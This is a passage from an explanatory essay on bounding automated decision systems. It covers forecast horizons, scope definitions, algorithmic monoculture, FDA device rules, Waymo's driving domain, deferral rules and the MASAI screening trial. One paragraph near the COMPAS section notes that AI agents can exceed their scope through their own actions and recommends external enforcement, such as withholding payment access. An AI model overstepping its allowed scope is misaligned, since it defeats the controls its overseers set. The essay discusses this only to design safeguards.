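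The *Comptroller's Handbook*, published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, limits how banks set the period over which they forecast losses. A bank generally may not claim that it can't forecast at all and rely only on history. It also may not assume that losses stop where its forecast does if there is even a remote risk of loss. It may shorten or lengthen the forecast period when uncertainty changes, but it generally shouldn't shorten the period and ignore relevant information it has. Otherwise, a bank could reduce its allowance for losses just before a recession by deciding that it could no longer forecast that far ahead.

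Historical loss rates serve the same purpose here as the simple reference forecast in a measure of skill. When a bank reverts to them, it accepts that its model adds nothing useful that far ahead. But CECL does not require the bank to prove this by testing its forecasts year by year. The OCC acknowledges that longer forecasts involve more judgment, so two careful banks with similar loans could choose different periods.

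CECL also governs only the allowance. A bank can revise that figure at the end of every reporting period, much as a receding-horizon controller revises its plan, but it can't take back a loan because the forecast has changed. The rule doesn't stop a bank from making a 30-year loan based on a two-year forecast.

### Three ways of setting the furthest horizon

| | Furthest horizon | What the institution commits | What it relies on beyond that horizon |
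|---|---|---|---|
| Zillow Offers | Three to six months, chosen in advance | The price of a home, until somebody buys it | No fallback for homes it owned or had agreed to buy |
| Epic sepsis model | Depends on the response each hospital chooses | Anything from a place on a watchlist to urgent treatment | Later scores and the clinicians' own observations |
| CECL | Chosen and justified by each lender, and reviewed every reporting period | An allowance that the lender can revise | Historical loss rates |

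Zillow had a definite forecast horizon and a published limit on error, but neither controlled how long it would own a home. In its last full quarter of buying, it bought more than three times as many homes as it sold, while renovations were already falling behind. If it had bought only as many homes as it could renovate and sell within six months, its price forecasts would have been no better, but it would have had fewer homes to sell at a loss when those forecasts turned out wrong. It would also have grown more slowly, and Barton said the business could become consistently profitable only at scale.

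## Setting the boundaries of an automated decision domain

A cap on Zillow's purchases would have limited how many cases its pricing model decided. The number of cases is one part of a model's scope of application. An institution can write down this scope in six parts, shown here for an imaginary bank.

| Part of the scope | What the bank writes down |
|---|---|
| Population | Salaried adults with at least two years of credit history |
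| Place | Applications from one country, through branches or the website |
| Outcome predicted | Falling 90 days behind on this loan within 24 months |
| Actions allowed | Approve the loan or pass it to an officer, but never refuse it |
| Stakes | Loans of up to $10,000 |
| Number of cases | Up to 500 a month, with a review before any increase |

The population, task and setting can each change while the software stays the same. Liu and colleagues note that many public agencies can't build their own tools and have to use publicly available or commercial ones. Developers usually designed these for different conditions, so the accuracy a vendor reports may not hold for the agency's use. In one outside test, Epic's original sepsis model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts on 18% of all hospitalized patients.

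Stakes and the number of cases affect whether automation is worthwhile. Robohub's *To err is algorithm* (2017) gives the average value of an automated decision as a × r − (1 − a) × p, where a is the chance that the decision is correct, r is the reward if it is and p is the penalty if it isn't. Suppose a bank earns $1 from each correct decision and loses $9 on each wrong one. The model must be right more than 90% of the time for the bank to make money. If it is right in 95% of 10,000 ordinary cases, the bank earns $5,000. The bank then adds 10,000 unusual cases, in which the model is right 85% of the time, and loses $5,000 on them. Overall accuracy is now 90% and the total gain is zero, so the bank should have evaluated the unusual cases separately.

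According to the essay, accuracy will probably decline as a model makes more decisions, because it is applied to more unusual cases and people have more reason to game it. More decisions also provide more data to train on, which could improve accuracy, and the essay offers no measurements to show which effect is stronger.

### Narrow and wide domains

A narrow domain leaves less data to learn from. Suppose a bank has 10,000 past loans spread evenly over ten regions, and 5% of them defaulted. The bank can estimate the default rate to within about 0.4 percentage points using all the loans, but only to within about 1.4 points using the 1,000 loans from a single region.

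Narrow domains also create more handovers. A hospital with separate sepsis models for its emergency department, wards and intensive care unit has to decide which score to use when a patient moves, and two models may give the same patient conflicting scores on the same day.

Good average results across a wide domain can hide poor results in part of it. If the default rate is 4.5% in nine of the bank's regions and 9.5% in the tenth, a model that assigns every borrower a 5% risk is well calibrated overall but understates the risk in the tenth region by nearly half. The bank can avoid part of this trade-off by training the model on all ten regions, testing it in each one, and letting it decide only in the regions where it passes.

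Hiring models can pass a test for disparities between groups when all jobs are pooled, yet fail it for individual jobs. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4.2 million applications that the company pymetrics screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games, and a model compares their play with that of current employees in the job. Under US guidelines, a hiring process may deserve investigation if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most-selected group's and the gap is statistically significant. Among applicants who reported their race, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and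 those positions received about 26% of Black applicants' applications.

Using one model across a wide domain also repeats its mistakes everywhere. If a bank's only model misreads a new kind of payslip, every applicant who has one suffers, whereas the same mistake by one loan officer in a hundred would harm about 1% of them.

### When many institutions use one model

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same model or similar ones. It can do harm even when the shared model is better than what each institution used before. Suppose a strong candidate applies to two firms. Each firm's recruiters independently overlook 15% of such candidates, while a shared model overlooks 10%. Each firm gains by switching to the model, but the chance that both overlook her rises from 2.25% (0.15 × 0.15) to 10%. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social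 Welfare*, proved that when decision-makers converge on a more accurate algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall in this way, even without an unexpected shock.

The best field evidence comes from the pymetrics data. Of the applicants who sought four positions, 10% got no recommendation. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, and four independent screenings at that rate would reject about 3% of applicants every time. Of those who sought ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, although that is only about 20 people. Bommasani and colleagues calculated a more exact baseline from each position's own rejection rate, and total rejection exceeded it for every number of applications. One reason is that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so a bad session can count against her at several employers.

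For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalyzed an experiment in which economists sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. Total rejection was about as common there as chance would predict, but the economists had designed the applicants to be about equally appealing. Real applicants differ in ability, and even independent recruiters would tend to reject the same weak ones. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicants' quality, so the data can't show how much of the extra rejection was a mistake.

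Total exclusion also depends on how widely people apply. When pymetrics ran 939 of the applicants through 495 of its models, each applicant got at least 52 recommendations. In a more realistic simulation, applicants had to submit 25 applications to bring the chance of total rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

Using different vendors may not make decisions independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two language models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. They also simulated 20 firms that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants the model ranked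 highest. About 20% of applicants got no interview from any firm, compared with 0.3% if each firm had chosen applicants at random. As in the pymetrics data, some of that agreement may be correct.

How often models make the same errors depends on how developers build and use them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) found that sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike, while sharing a large general-purpose model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) found that when leading models had to choose a candidate, their errors coincided more than 75% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When the models could decline to choose, their errors coincided less often than expected by chance.

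In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply that monoculture need not exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one under any ranking. A candidate who ranks second at one firm may rank first at the next, because the first firm has already hired the top candidate. This argument fits hiring better than lending. The number of jobs stays roughly the same however firms rank people, but a bank can lend to everyone who passes its threshold, so an error that all banks share can reduce the total number of loans.

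Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the information lost when firms share one estimate. In their simulations, firms that each made their own rough estimates of 1,000 candidates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of each candidate. A single model that averaged all the separate estimates did best, but collecting them would cost money and may not be practical.

They think the loss of exploration may be the strongest objection. If one bank wrongly refuses self-employed applicants, another may lend to them and discover that they repay. If every bank uses the same model, nobody gets that evidence. In another simulation, people chose repeatedly between two options and always took the one with the better record so far. Separate groups that kept their own records were more likely to identify the better option than one large group that shared all its records.

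A bank can't remove this risk by narrowing its model's scope, because the risk depends on which models other banks use. Bommasani and colleagues want government agencies to monitor how far employers depend on the same vendors. But Hedden and Raghavan point out that a shared model has an advantage for regulators, because discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

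### The intended use of a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates a medical device partly by its *intended use*, the general purpose for which the manufacturer offers it. The device's *indications for use* specify the condition and patients it is meant for. A company with permission to sell software that detects strokes on adults' brain scans can't simply advertise it for finding tumors in children.

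This boundary determines what the manufacturer has to test and may promise. It restricts doctors less, since they may generally use a legally sold device for another purpose, and it doesn't prevent a hospital from using the software on patients for whom nobody has tested it.

Retraining a model can also require a new FDA review, as significant changes to a device normally do. A *predetermined change control plan* lets the agency approve specified changes in advance. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) explains that the manufacturer submits the plan with its original application and can then make those changes without applying again. According to FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the changes, include a protocol for making and testing them, and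 assess their benefits and risks.

A plan for a sepsis device might allow retraining every six months on data from new hospitals, if the updated model still catches 80% of cases in each age group. Otherwise, the old version stays in use. Such a plan allows changes to the model but not to its purpose, so a version that ordered antibiotics by itself instead of alerting a nurse would need a new application.

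Generative AI is harder to confine because it accepts almost any question. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use it. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports the agency's concern that a device can begin a conversation by giving a patient information and end it by telling the patient what to do. The FDA is considering grading such devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could cause. It may also accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards.

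### Where an automated vehicle may drive

An automated vehicle's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds, weather and times of day. A driverless taxi has no driver to take over, so it must detect when it is about to leave those conditions, then stop safely.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, expands its domain in steps. In a new city, human drivers first map the streets, then specialists run tests, and the company offers a commercial service only after that, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). Waymo also shrinks the domain when it finds a problem. In May 2026 it stopped driving on freeways in Phoenix and other cities to correct how its cars handle construction sites. It did this even though federal records showed no Waymo crash connected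 with freeway construction in Phoenix, according to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026).

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Crashes that caused serious injury or death were 95% less frequent.

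These averages combine different cities. In Phoenix, Waymo had 0.58 injury crashes per million miles up to December 2025, 71% below the human benchmark of 1.98. Human drivers there have about half the crash rate of the five-city benchmark, so Waymo has less room to improve on them. The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to Waymo's results in Madrid, where it plans to arrive in 2027.

The total number of crashes can rise while the rate falls. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although it had fewer per mile. A city that limits fleet size needs to look at both the total and the rate.

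The 82% comes from Waymo's own analysis. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that found Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers. But the institute's president, David Harkey, warned that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Other critics object that the human benchmark includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. Evidence on deaths alone is also thin, because at the recent US average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the distance Waymo has driven.

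### How far a new case is from the training data

Toxicologists use models that predict a chemical's effects, such as whether it will poison fish, from its molecular structure. They need to know which new chemicals a model can handle. The validation principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) call for each model to have a defined *applicability domain*, meaning the kinds of chemicals for which its predictions are reliable.

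The simplest method checks whether each feature of the new chemical lies within the range of the training data. This can miss unusual combinations of features. If the training chemicals were either small and soluble in water or large and soluble in fat, a small, fat-soluble molecule would pass the checks on size and solubility even though the training data included nothing like it.

*Leverage* measures distance from the center of the training data and takes account of how the features vary together. For a model with one feature, it is

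h = 1/n + (x − m)² / S

Here n is the number of training chemicals, x is the new chemical's value, m is the training average, and S is the sum of the squared differences from that average. A common warning level is 3p/n, where p is the number of quantities estimated in fitting the model. Suppose a straight-line model (p = 2) is fitted to 30 chemicals with an average of 2 and an S of 30. The warning level is then 0.2. A chemical with a value of 3 has a leverage of 0.07 and is inside the domain, while one with a value of 5 has a leverage of 0.33 and is outside.

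Leverage can miss a gap in the middle of the data, so toxicologists also measure the distance to the nearest training examples. For molecules, they often use *Tanimoto similarity*, the number of structural features two molecules share divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one has 8 features, the other has 10, and they share 6, the similarity is 6/12, or 0.5.

A range check can miss gaps within the range. The pneumonia records contained heart rates of zero and above 120, but none between 40 and 120, so a new patient with a true heart rate of 80 would pass the check. Comparing the patient's heart rate with the nearest recorded values would reveal the gap.

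A case's distance from the training data only warns that a prediction may be wrong. Two very similar molecules can have very different effects, and no measure of distance can detect a difference in something nobody recorded. A distance measure would also have missed EuroSCORE's main fault, because better surgery had lowered the risk for patients whose features looked the same as those of earlier patients. An institution should check on past cases whether errors increase with distance before it uses a cut-off to decide which cases go to a person.

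### Limiting what the model may do

A boundary can also restrict actions. In work from 1977 and 1984, the economist Bengt Holmström analyzed how much freedom to give a delegate who knows more than the person in charge but wants something slightly different.

Suppose a bank lets software set credit-card limits. The ideal limit for a customer is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for $10,000. The software predicts each customer's ideal limit exactly, but its developer trained it to increase interest income, so its target is 0.1 too high. The bank's loss is the squared difference between the limit set and the ideal.

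If the software sets limits without restrictions, it is always off by 0.1, and the loss is 0.1², or 0.0100. If the bank instead gives every customer the same limit, the best choice is 0.5, and the average loss is 1/12, or 0.0833. Delegating is therefore much better than not delegating, even though the software is biased.

A cap improves the result further. For a bias of b and a cap of c, the average loss is

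b² × (c − b) + [b³ + (1 − c)³] / 3

The first term covers customers for whom the software would choose a limit below the cap, and the second covers the rest. The loss falls to its minimum of 0.0087 when c = 1 − b, which is 0.9 here. This cap never increases the error for any customer. When the ideal is between 0.8 and 1, the software sets the limit at 0.9, at most 0.1 from the ideal. A stricter cap of 0.8 would bring the loss back to 0.0100, because it would hold down too many limits that should be high. A minimum limit would not help, because the limit the software would choose without a cap is never too low.

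| Bias | Best cap | Loss with full freedom | Loss with the best cap | Loss without delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.0100 | 0.0087 | 0.0833 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 | 0.0833 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2500 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

At a bias of 0.3, giving the software full freedom is worse than not delegating, but delegating with a cap is still worthwhile. At a bias of 0.5, the software would always give at least 0.5 without a cap, so under the best cap it gives everyone exactly 0.5. Delegation then gains the bank nothing, because it could have given everyone 0.5 without the software.

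The example assumes that the software can identify each customer's ideal limit and that the bank knows the size and direction of the bias. Real models are much less accurate, which reduces the benefit of giving them freedom. A bank that is wrong about the direction of the bias could also put its cap at the wrong end of the range.

### From treatment planning to prison sentences

A written boundary has little effect if people stop observing it. The company Northpointe developed the COMPAS risk scores to help corrections departments place offenders, supervise them and plan their treatment. But officials in Wisconsin began to include the scores in the reports that judges read before sentencing.

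Prosecutors linked Eric Loomis to a drive-by shooting in 2013. He denied taking part in it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk for reoffending. His pre-sentence report included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

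COMPAS scores now helped decide between prison and probation, as well as what treatment someone received, so the stakes were higher than before. It was also unclear whether the scores were accurate in Wisconsin, because COMPAS compared offenders with a national sample and the state had not yet completed a study of the tool's accuracy for its own population.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted how judges may use COMPAS scores. Judges may consider the scores when deciding, for example, whether to divert a low-risk offender from prison or what conditions of supervision to impose. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support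 the sentence. The court required reports containing the scores to warn that COMPAS was not developed for sentencing, that its method is a trade secret, that it relies on data about groups, that some studies suggest it disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk, and that it needs regular checking as populations change.

The ruling allowed the wider use but tried to limit the score's influence. That limit is difficult to enforce, because a judge who has seen "high risk" can give other reasons for a long sentence without knowing how much the label affected it. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score, and the court accepted this. A court could draw a firmer boundary by withholding the score until the judge had decided whether to impose prison and for how long.

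People used COMPAS beyond its original purpose. AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves over many steps, can also exceed their scope through their own actions, and their scope has to include a limit on task length. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures tasks by how long a skilled person would need for them. In December 2025, it first estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80% of the time only on tasks of up to 27 minutes. Newer systems can handle longer tasks, but the gap between these two times shows how much the permitted length depends on the failure rate an institution can accept. The times measure an amount of work, which an agent may finish in minutes, not how far ahead it can predict. An agent that succeeds on long tasks may still exceed its limits, so an institution needs to enforce them outside the model,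 for example by giving a loan agent no access to the system that sends payments.

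## Which cases a model should refer to a person

Even within a well-chosen scope, some cases are harder to predict than others. A bank's model may give one applicant a 1% chance of default and another a 45% chance. The bank can let the model decide the first application and pass the second to a loan officer. Researchers call this referral, deferral or "classification with rejection", where rejecting a case means declining to predict its outcome.

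### Chow's rule

In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a model that may decline to answer. Count a correct answer as 0, an error as 1 and a referral as d, a fraction of an error. If the most likely class has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average and referring costs d. The model should therefore refer a case when

p < 1 − d

When d is 0.2, the model answers only if its best answer has a probability of at least 80%. On a yes-or-no question, it answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80%, answers no when it is below 20%, and refers the cases in between to a person. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability matters only near these limits, since the answer is the same at 88% as at 96%. If d were above 0.5, the model would never refer a yes-or-no question, because the more likely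 answer always has a probability of at least 50%.

The same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others. The bank with the 10% threshold counted a needless refusal as 1 and a default as 9. Suppose it counts a referral as 0.5. That is less than the average loss from either refusing the woman with a 15% risk or lending to her, so the bank should refer her. The model would lend below a risk of about 5.6%, refuse above 50%, and refer everyone in between.

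As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains, Chow showed that each further referral removes fewer errors, because the first cases referred are the ones the model is most likely to get wrong.

Chow assumed that the model's probabilities were correct. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others, who showed that Chow's rule does badly when the probabilities contain large errors and proposed a separate threshold for each class instead.

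### When the reviewer can also be wrong

Chow's d is a single number that has to cover everything that happens after a referral. It helps to split it in two, because people make mistakes and their time costs money. An institution should refer a case when

model's expected error > person's expected error + cost of review

Suppose an agency has 1,000 cases. The model gets 1% of the easiest 700 wrong, 10% of the next 200 and 40% of the hardest 100. People get 8% of cases wrong, and each human review counts as much as 0.05 of an error.

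| Cases referred | Model's errors | People's errors | Cost of reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Hardest 100 | 27 | 8 | 5 | 40 |
| Hardest 300 | 7 | 24 | 15 | 46 |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 80 | 50 | 130 |

The threshold is 8% + 5%, or 13%, so the agency should refer only the hardest 100 cases. If it counted the cost of reviews but not reviewers' mistakes, it would set the threshold at 5% and refer 300. Having a person decide every case costs nearly twice as much as referring none, even though it sounds more cautious.

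The 8% is an average, and cases that are hard for a model, such as a blurred X-ray, are often hard for people too. If people err on 30% of the hardest 100 cases, referring those cases cuts total errors only from 67 to 62. If they err on more than 35%, referral increases the total. An agency therefore needs to know how often its staff err on the cases it would send them. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) allows for this by stating Chow's rule with a penalty for referral that can vary from case to case.

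### Learning to defer

Suppose a bank's model errs on 20% of applications from farmers and 20% of those from online traders. The bank's loan officers know farming well and err on only 5% of the farmers' applications, but they err on 25% of the traders'. A rule based on the model's uncertainty would treat the two groups alike. If a review costs 5% as much as a wrong decision, the bank should refer the farmers' applications to the officers and let the model decide the traders'.

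*Learning to defer* means training a model to make this distinction. *Predict Responsibly* (2017), by Madras and others, compared it with ordinary rejection, using simulated decision-makers with different strengths and weaknesses. The training data included both the decision-maker's answer and the correct answer to each case, so training could reduce the combined errors of the model and the decision-maker. At every rate of referral, decisions were more accurate with learning to defer than with rejection based on the model's uncertainty. The best combinations were also more accurate than either the decision-maker or an ordinary model alone.

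Training such a system is difficult because the number of errors changes in jumps, while the usual training methods need a penalty that changes smoothly. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) treat "refer" as one more class the model can choose, with a lower penalty for choosing it when the expert got the case right. Their smooth penalty extends the log loss used to train ordinary classifiers. They prove that it is *consistent*, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough model, minimizing it leads to the best division of cases between model and expert.

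The method needs records of what people decided in cases whose correct answers are known. A bank lacks such records for applicants its officers refused, because it can't observe whether they would have repaid. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) lists later papers on missing expert answers, uneven workloads and groups of experts that change over time.

People's behavior can also change once they work with a model. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed a hospital system that introduced AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists at first rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, but by the second year they rejected 12%. A referral rule fitted to their early decisions could have been out of date by then.

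### Conformal prediction

A model can also return a set of possible answers instead of one. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others began developing in the 1990s, makes these sets just large enough to contain the correct answer in a chosen share of cases, such as 90%.

Suppose a bank sets aside 99 past loans that it didn't use to train its model. It scores each loan as 1 minus the probability the model had given to the actual outcome. If the model gave repayment 80% and the borrower repaid, the score is 0.2. The 90th smallest score is 0.7. For a new applicant, the bank puts an outcome in the set if its score would be 0.7 or less, which means the model gives it a probability of at least 30%. An applicant with a 15% risk of default gets a set containing only "repay", so the model decides. An applicant with a 40% risk gets both outcomes, so an officer decides.

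The 90% rate assumes that the new loan is like the other 99. Its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This is true however bad the model is, although a bad model will usually produce more two-outcome sets and so more referrals.

The guarantee assumes that the 100th loan is "like the other 99" in the sense of *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the 100 loans is equally probable. If a recession begins after the bank has collected its 99 loans, this assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds.

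The guarantee is also only an average over all applicants. Suppose the model gives 400 of 1,000 applicants a set with both outcomes and the other 600 a set with one. A set with both can't be wrong, so if 90% of all sets are right, the 100 wrong ones are all among the 600 applicants the model decides on, an error rate of about 17%. Coverage can also be 90% overall but much lower for a small group. The bank can sort the scores separately for each group if it has enough past loans from each.

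### Confident errors on unfamiliar cases

Referral rules fail when a model assigns a high probability to a wrong answer, which can easily happen with cases unlike those in its training data. An ordinary classifier has to divide 100% of the probability among the outcomes it was trained to predict, and it has no separate output for unfamiliar cases.

Suppose a logistic regression has one feature, x, and sets the log-odds of repayment at 2x. If x was between −1 and 1 in all the training cases, the model gave none of them a probability of repayment above 88%. It gives a new applicant with an x of 5 a probability of 99.995%, although the bank has never seen anyone like her. Chow's rule would leave her case to the model. In the agency's example, if the model had estimated its error on the hardest 100 cases at 1% instead of 40%, the agency would have referred none of them and the total cost would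 have stayed at 67.

Conformal prediction doesn't solve this, because an unfamiliar case breaks its assumption. Learning to defer doesn't solve it either, because it has no examples of such cases to learn from. An institution therefore needs a separate check that each case is inside the model's applicability domain. Even that check would miss errors like the one about pneumonia patients with asthma, who were well represented in the data. People have to review a random sample of the cases in which the model was confident to find those errors.

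Most institutions never learn how many confident errors they make, because nobody rechecks the cases that were decided with confidence. Breast screening is an exception, because some of the cancers it misses are diagnosed before the next screening. Doctors call these *interval cancers*.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared an older and a newer version of a commercial model that scores breast X-rays from 1 to 10. Of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the older version gave 87.1% the top score and the newer one 93.5%. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers, which radiologists had missed at screening. A rule that referred only mammograms scoring 10 to a person would have passed over more than half of the interval cancers.

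A low score for an interval cancer isn't always an error, because the cancer may not have been visible yet. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier images of 46 interval cancers. They classed 19 as true negatives, 8 as plain misses and 19 as showing minimal signs. The AI model marked the right spot in 16 of the 46 and the wrong spot in 11. Both studies used ordinary screening images, so they provide little evidence of how a model would score less familiar ones, such as those from a new type of scanner.

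### The MASAI breast-screening trial

In European breast screening programs, two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish trial that used AI to decide which images needed a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The analysis excluded 19 of them.

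The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination a score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each score. One radiologist read examinations scored 1–9, and two read those scored 10. The system flagged the top 1% separately, and radiologists were to call these women back for more tests unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. For scores of 8 and above, it also marked suspicious areas on the image. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were to reveal the marks only at the end of their own reading. They could take difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together. The software failed for 342 women, who got standard care.

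| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analyzed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity (share of these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer not called back) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

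AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same rate of false alarms. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive ones that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial's main result came later, because researchers had to wait two years to count the interval cancers. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, report 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept anything up to 20% higher as "non-inferior", and the top of the margin of error fell just within that limit. This doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, although Lund University's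 *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases". Sensitivity improved by a statistically significant amount, but only for invasive cancers, not for those still confined to the milk ducts or lobules.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Later screenings would probably have found some of the other 65, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues argue against this last possibility because they saw no increase in the lowest-grade cancers, which are the most likely to be harmless. The question remains open because, as Sánchez notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), no MASAI analysis measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

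In MASAI, a radiologist still read every scan, and the score determined whether a second one did too. The trial is therefore good evidence for using a model to decide where a second opinion is needed, but not for letting it clear the low-scoring 70% without a radiologist. The trial also changed both the number of readers and the help they got from scores and marks, so we can't tell from it how much each contributed. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI-supported screening.

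Some medical systems make the first decision alone. Sánchez describes a trial of software that looks for diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its results. Among 900 people with diabetes, it detected the disease in 87.2% of those who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of those who didn't. About 13 of every 100 people with the disease therefore get a negative result that no specialist reviews.

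### Sending each X-ray to a radiologist or to AI

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested whether radiologists who read a case should also see the AI's prediction. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists judged chest X-rays from 324 past patients, with and without the AI's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, which the AI didn't have. Since most chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

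The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.85. Statistically combining a radiologist's judgment with the AI's prediction would have raised the AUC to 0.88, so each contained information the other lacked. But showing radiologists the prediction did not make them more accurate on average. It made them more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, and less accurate when the prediction was uncertain. Showing them the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%.

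Agarwal and colleagues trace the problem to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view. They also treated the two as independent evidence, although both came partly from the same image. If the same shadow makes a radiologist suspect a disease and raises the AI's predicted probability, the prediction adds little, but the radiologist may count the shadow twice.

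The researchers then calculated whether each case should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction, using only that prediction to sort the cases. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 per case. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lungs, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to 51%, and in most of these they should not see the AI's prediction. Compared with sending every case to radiologists, this division saves about $4.90 per case and reduces the harm from errors.

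Agarwal and colleagues derived this division from the experimental data and did not test it in a hospital. Radiologists who know they receive only the uncertain cases might work differently. The AI was an academic model published in 2019, and the calculation covers one condition at a time. Radiologists in MASAI found more cancers while using AI scores and marks, so the finding that assistance doesn't help may not extend to other tasks or other ways of presenting the prediction.

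A second experiment supports dividing cases between the AI and people, but not hiding the AI's prediction from people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to check facts online with AI predictions. People again gave the predictions too little weight, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. In the paper's 2025 version, the best policy lets the AI decide the cases in which it is confident and sends the rest to people, along with its prediction. However, showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the gain from dividing the cases.

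## What human judgement adds and what human review misses

Sending a case to a person helps only if that person decides it better than the model would have. Psychologists have compared people with formulas since the 1940s. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin predicted the first-term grades of 162 college freshmen with an equation that used only their high school rank and their score on an aptitude test. The college's counselors predicted the same grades with much more information, including other test results and an interview with each student, but the equation was slightly more accurate.

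### Formulas against experts

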